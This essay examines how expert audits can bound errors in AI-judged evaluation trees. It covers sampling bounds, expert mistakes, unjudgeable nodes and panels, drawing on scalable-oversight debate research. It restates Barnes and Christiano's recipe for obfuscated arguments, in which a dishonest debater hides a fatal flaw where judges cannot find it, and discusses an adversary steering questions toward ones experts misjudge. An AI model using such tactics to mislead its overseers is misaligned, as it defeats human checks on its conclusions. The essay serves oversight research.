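Four of the five solutions contained a false step that the specialists had accepted. One cited a theorem that doesn't exist. Another, about a rectangle cut into smaller ones, assumed that every cut runs all the way across, which is false even for some divisions into three rectangles. The fifth solution left out half of the proof, an argument that takes a full page in the official solution, so it would not be a proof even if all its steps were correct.

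Of the solutions that passed a check of every step, 12% were wrong. An audit that samples steps can't do better than a full check by the same experts. If these experts had audited a random sample of steps and found no errors, they might have calculated an upper bound on the error rate well below 12%, and that bound would have been false. Most of the failures came from the experts' own mistakes, which an audit could detect only by testing the experts. The missing half of the proof is an error in how the work was split into steps, which a list of the steps doesn't show.

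Parts can also look worse than the whole. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after corrections. An audit that counted every mistake as a failure would have rejected all 11 preprints. Experts should therefore record whether each mistake would change the verdict at its node, and count it as a local error only if it would.

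### Subtask scores and success on the whole task

Lyu and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether high scores for the small parts of a task mean the whole is sound. They studied agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves. Before a copy starts work, the parent writes a weighted list of success criteria for the subtask. Afterwards, the same model scores the result from 0 to 1 against that list. In the main experiments, agents built on the small model Qwen3-4B played two kinds of text game. In one, they crafted items from recipes, and a program could check every subtask. In the other, they cooked several dishes in a shared kitchen, and a program could check only the final result.

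The researchers trained agents on these scores and measured how often they completed whole tasks. For comparison, they also trained agents on a pass or fail for each subtask, given by a program in the crafting game and by an AI judge in the kitchen. Before the model had learned to write good criteria, using its scores instead of pass or fail raised success in the crafting game from 68.9% to 72.3% but lowered it slightly in the kitchen, from 51.9% to 51.1%. After the researchers trained the model to write criteria that ranked successful attempts at a subtask above failed ones, success rose to 74.8% in the crafting game and 60.3% in the kitchen. Scores tied to known outcomes were evidently more useful than those the model gave its own work without this training.

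Rewarding criteria only for spreading out the scores had the opposite effect, and success in the crafting game fell to 65.8%. Scores can vary widely without separating good work from bad, so an auditor should compare subtask scores with expert verdicts before using them to decide where to send experts.

In another test, the fully trained agent made two attempts at each node and kept the one with the higher score. Success on whole kitchen tasks rose from 65.1% to 67.5%. This gain is smaller than the 3.5-point standard deviation between runs without selection, so it could be chance. An untrained model gained nothing from choosing by its own scores. If the scores tracked success on the whole task closely, picking the better of two attempts at every node should have helped more, unless the two attempts were usually alike.

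Success on whole tasks also depended on how the agent divided them up, which the scores for individual subtasks don't measure. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for handing over large, useful parts of a task that they went on to complete. This made no real difference in the crafting game, where subtasks are nearly independent. In the kitchen, where agents compete for the same knife or wait for someone to open a door, average success rose by 4.8 points, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 5.4% to 22.9%. High subtask scores are probably weaker evidence about the whole task when the subtasks depend on one another.

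All of this evidence comes from training agents, so it shows whether the scores were useful as rewards, not how often a high score was right. The paper doesn't report how often tasks with high subtask scores succeeded. The crafting game would allow a direct test, because a program can check each subtask and the finished item. Researchers could use the program to check a random sample of subtasks, estimate the error rate of the scores, calculate the bound for whole tasks, and compare it with the actual failure rate.

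## When experts cannot judge the sampled step unaided

The bounds on wrong final verdicts assume that experts recognise a faulty step when they check one. Experts may be unable to decide, decide wrongly, disagree with one another, or do well on familiar questions but badly on the unusual ones that an evaluation tree produces. Checking more nodes solves none of these problems. If experts can't judge 10% of the sampled nodes, the audit can't rule out that about 10% of all nodes are wrong, but the 8.5% bound on wrong final verdicts holds only if at most about 0.3% are wrong.

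### When the answer is "cannot tell"

Suppose that experts audit 300 random nodes. They can't judge 30 of them, and they find 3 local errors among the other 270. The 30 unjudged nodes may all be right or all be wrong, so the share of errors in the sample lies between

3 / 300 = 1% and (3 + 30) / 300 = 11%.

If a share u of the nodes goes unjudged and the error rate among the others is e, the overall rate lies between (1 − u)e and (1 − u)e + u. The width of this range is u, however many nodes the experts check. Doing 30,000 audits instead of 300 would give more precise estimates of both ends, but they would still be 10 points apart. Allowing for chance in the sample of 300 raises the upper end to about 14% at 95% confidence.

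An error rate of 11% means an average of 3.4 local errors per report, so the audit puts no limit on wrong final verdicts. Counting just one unjudged node as an error in an otherwise clean sample of 1,092 raises the bound on wrong final verdicts from 8.5% to 13.4%.

Dropping the 30 nodes that experts could not judge and reporting 3 errors in 270, or 1.1%, is correct only if the AI judge is wrong as often on those nodes as on the others. A question that is too hard for an expert may well be harder for the AI judge too. A developer could assume that the AI judge is wrong on at most half of the 30 nodes, which would cap the error rate in the sample at 6%, but 15 of the 18 errors in that figure would be assumed.

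The developer should also report which levels the unjudged nodes come from. If the experts can't judge any of the ten or so final verdicts in the sample, the audit provides no evidence about errors at the last step.

### The floor set by the experts' own mistakes

An expert who gives a confident wrong answer leaves no such trace. Let J be the share of nodes where the AI judge is wrong, E the share where the expert is wrong, and D the share where the two disagree. Wherever the judge is wrong, either the expert is right and disagrees with it, or the expert is wrong too. So

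J ≤ D + E.

The audit measures only D. Even if the experts checked all 31,000 nodes and agreed with the judge on every one, J could still be as high as E, because the experts and the judge could make the same mistakes. Without other evidence about those mistakes, no number of audits can certify an error rate below E. To support the 8.5% bound, the experts would have to be wrong on fewer than one node in 365, before allowing for sampling error. The specialists tested by Huang and colleagues were far less accurate than that, even with help from AI verifiers.

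Missed errors are more dangerous than false objections because they make the evaluation look better than it is. If experts miss 40% of local errors, a clean audit of 1,092 nodes supports a bound of 14.2% instead of 8.5%, and restoring the lower bound takes 1,820 clean checks. If experts never miss an error but object to 1% of sound verdicts, a perfect evaluation will draw about 11 objections in 1,092 checks and fail the audit.

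Correcting for the experts' mistakes with planted errors and known sound nodes would require measuring their error rates very precisely. If experts object to 2% of sound verdicts, estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 75,000 sound nodes with known answers, more than twice as many as the tree contains.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Even an expert who is right about almost every step can be useless as a check on the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had people debate physics questions in front of judges who found much easier physics problems hard. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and they give a recipe in formal logic:

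1. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false.
2. Argue that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these is false. If A is true it is the second, and otherwise it is the first.
3. Defend each of the two in the same way with a new statement. Now exactly one of four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.
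4. Continue. After ten rounds, one claim in 1,024 is false.

An expert who accepts all 1,024 claims is right about 99.9% of them, but F is still false. An honest argument of the same length looks almost the same to a judge, since a randomly checked step will almost always be sound in either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formalizes the problem by letting both the human judge and the AI debaters answer "I don't know". If exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater knows which, they are no better off than an auditor of a strict tree.

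A random audit of many reports does better than a debater here because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing where the flaw is. Suppose each of the 1,000 reports has one hidden flaw among its 31 nodes. A uniform sample of 1,092 nodes will contain about 35 flawed ones. The audit will reveal the problem if experts recognise these flaws when they see them. Otherwise it will find no errors, even though every final verdict may be wrong.

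In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, an expert can examine a flawed step without seeing the flaw. A quick test proves that a certain very large number is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but nobody can say which without finding a factor, which is far beyond any known method. An expert asked to check either claim should therefore answer "cannot tell". An audit that counts this answer against the evaluation will fail the evaluation, while an audit that requires a yes or no may pass it.

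Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool judges, because judges could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Judges had no similar warning about the physics arguments. Barnes and Christiano also found honest arguments hard to judge. Two honest argument trees had about 30 nodes each when less than half of the argument was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favour the honest side. With a 1% error rate at each of 31 nodes, up to 31% of final verdicts could be wrong.

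The evidence is limited because the debaters were people and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They conclude that an argument should be trusted only if it is small enough, or robust enough, that a random search would find a flaw.

### Stating a probability instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to locate the error:

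1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement settles the matter.

Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors. Bob errs when his probabilities differ from the human judgement or are inconsistent from one round to the next. Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, neither side knows which, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one after another similar round, which gains her very little. The paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't profitably challenge,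 using not much more computing power than she has. The proof requires each split to have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra one.

Bob could also use this tactic dishonestly, by casting a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument. A step is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each of its sub-answers is wrong with probability at most ε. In the earlier example, where two-thirds of studies support a drug, flaws in a quarter of the supporting studies would overturn the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. Under the pass rule for research reports, one wrong claim in five is enough to make the conclusion wrong,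 so ρ is 5, the highest possible value for five sub-answers.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ raised to the number of levels. For two levels of five subclaims each, that is 25, the same as if Bob picked subclaims at random. The protocol therefore gives a strict tree no advantage on this measure.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the method is useful only when she can find stable ones. A false argument should lose either way. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for any single verdict. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated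 arguments are a problem, since rejecting every suspicious argument was always possible and the hard part is accepting the honest ones.

An audit could borrow the idea by asking experts for the probability of an error at each node instead of a yes or no. In the argument with 1,024 claims, an expert who gives each claim a 0.1% chance of error has reported doubts that add up to about 100%, whereas answering "sound" 1,024 times would record none of that doubt. This would work only if experts could tell a doubt of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, which seems difficult.

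### When experts disagree

If a question has one right answer and two experts disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. So if pairs of experts disagree on 10% of nodes, their average error rate is at least 5%. Agreement proves much less, because people with the same training may make the same mistake.

Some of the clearest measurements of expert agreement come from medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies published up to January 2026, including two with large panels. In HealthBench, which used 262 physicians, the physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 on an F1 scale where 1 is perfect, and the AI judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. In MedHELM, which used 49 clinicians from 14 specialties, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.43 among clinicians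 and 0.47 for a jury of AI judges. On such tasks, comparing an AI judge with one clinician can't show whether the judge is worse than the clinician.

Agreement between AI judges and people was highest on structured documentation (0.82 to 0.93) and lowest on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). If the same holds in a tree, experts will probably agree least about the section and final verdicts, which already take longest to check. Few of the studies could have measured this, since 13 had no human evaluators and the median among the rest was three.

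Some of this disagreement isn't error. Two doctors can defend different treatments for the same patient, and a local error rate has no clear meaning for a question with several defensible answers. Barnes and Christiano faced a milder version of this problem when debaters couldn't agree on what a physics problem meant. They had someone rule on the question's meaning without seeing the debate, and they asked judges which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true.

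An audit could similarly fix the meaning of each question beforehand, and count a verdict as a local error only if no one on a panel would defend it. This weakens the guarantee from "right" to "defensible", and a conclusion may not be defensible even if every verdict behind it is. If 90% of experts would accept each of a report's 25 claims, and their doubts about different claims are independent, only about 7% would accept all 25, so the audit would pass a report that nearly every expert would have failed.

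Wording can cause the same trouble. Buhl and colleagues point out that an AI system might define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each one looks true but the argument is invalid. Experts who see only leaves can't notice this, so an expert who checks a section verdict should also check that terms keep the same meaning throughout the section.

### Questions that only a tree would ask

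Experts who are reliable on the questions their profession normally raises may be unreliable on questions written by AI systems. In a May 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI proposed designing oversight that stays safe as long as people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, even if no one knows which ones.

In the proposed form of debate, Bob tries to refute Alice and may replace the human answers to a class of questions, as long as the class makes up at most ε of all questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors in the worst possible ε of the answers. To stop Bob from changing the class as he goes, a saved copy of him decides whether to reject each question, and the developer resets the copy every time. In the example tree, an ε of 1% would let Bob change 310 of the 31,000 verdicts. If each were in a different report,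 he could spoil 31% of the final verdicts.

How often experts are wrong depends on which questions one counts. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach human judges once AI debaters have learned to play well. Suppose experts always get one misleading kind of question wrong and all others right, and that kind makes up 1% of ordinary questions. If AI systems steer the debate so that it makes up 20% of the questions the experts judge, the experts will be wrong on 20%.

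A random audit of saved nodes automatically samples the induced distribution, which is an advantage over testing the AI judge on a standard benchmark. Auditors have to measure the experts' error rate on that distribution too. An error rate from professional exams or textbook questions is weak evidence of how often experts misjudge nodes that an AI system wrote, so the questions with known answers should come from the tree itself.

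In the discussion below the post, a reader asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no source of right answers. The reply suggested two approaches. Where teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, researchers could use those answers to learn something about ε if they know the distribution, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The reply conceded that this second option "isn't amazing". It chooses ε to keep the method competitive, so it provides no evidence about how often people are wrong. The first option does, but it can't reveal mistakes that the better team also makes.

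The reader also doubted that many arguments would hold up when Bob can rewrite answers. Bob could rewrite everything that bears on one particular drug, since that may be a tiny fraction of all medical questions.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in fields like mathematics, where researchers can compare their verdicts with the truth, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields without checkable answers. In those fields, researchers can look for known biases but will miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also list as a problem that nobody knows how low systematic error needs to be, though for the pass rule in the example, a ceiling of 0.274% of nodes can be calculated.

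### What time, panels, splitting and exclusion buy

When an expert can't judge a node, the natural remedy is more time. Suppose that experts spend eight more hours on each of the 30 unjudged nodes, 240 hours in all, and settle 24 of them. The range of possible error rates narrows from ten points to two. This is a real improvement if the score averages its nodes, but in a strict tree the six remaining nodes could still account for up to 0.62 local errors per report. If the experts can revisit only ten of the 30, they should choose them at random and count each result three times.

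Giving experts extra time preserves the guarantee only if the choice of which nodes get it doesn't depend on the AI verdict. If the developer asks for a second look only when an expert objects, the experts will withdraw false objections but won't find the errors they missed, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

A panel of experts gives fewer wrong answers than a single expert. The table assumes that each expert is wrong on 10% of nodes, independently of the others, and that the majority decides. The last column is the panel's error rate multiplied by 31 nodes, which is the tightest upper bound on the rate of wrong final verdicts that any number of audits could support.

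| Experts per node | Panel's error rate | Lowest possible bound on wrong final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | None |
| 3 | 2.8% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 8.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.8% |

A panel of seven experts uses up the whole 8.5% allowance. With nine, the audit needs about 1,620 nodes on which the panel never disagrees with the AI judge, or 14,600 individual checks. At the faster checking times, that takes about 8,100 expert hours, nearly half the time one expert would need to check every node in all 1,000 reports. Assuming the experts err independently is also generous. If 1% of the questions mislead nearly everyone in the field, no panel can get its error rate below 1%, and the bound can't fall below 31%.

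Splitting a hard node into easier ones helps when experts can judge the pieces. But it can take a lot of work, because an AI system may use a learned shortcut to do in one step what a person can follow only as a long series of small steps. In the model of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of an argument that a person can follow may be too long for even the AI system to write out. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts' experience often justifies 90% confidence in a claim even when they couldn't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

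Splitting also adds positions to the tree, and each needs about 35 checks of its own. An expert can avoid this by splitting the question privately while auditing a sampled node, which leaves the tree unchanged. Neither approach works against an obfuscated argument, which looks sounder the further someone splits it.

The easiest remedy is to exclude what experts can't judge and claim less. Buhl and colleagues' safety case does this by covering conceptual and empirical questions about AI research but leaving out those that involve value judgements. The developer has to fix the exclusion rule before drawing the sample, and the rule has to identify excluded nodes even in reports that nobody has audited, for instance by subject. Dropping nodes after an expert has given up on them only hides the range of possible error rates.

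The number of reports the guarantee still covers depends on how the nodes that experts cannot judge are distributed. If 10% of nodes are of this kind and are scattered at random, only about 4% of reports have none, so the guarantee would cover about 40 of 1,000 reports. If the same 3,100 nodes make up 100 whole reports on one difficult subject, it would cover the other 900. A small pilot audit, sorted by subject, could show which case is closer to the truth. The developer can then treat the reports the guarantee does not cover as failed, which stops unsound ones from passing but also rejects any sound ones among them.
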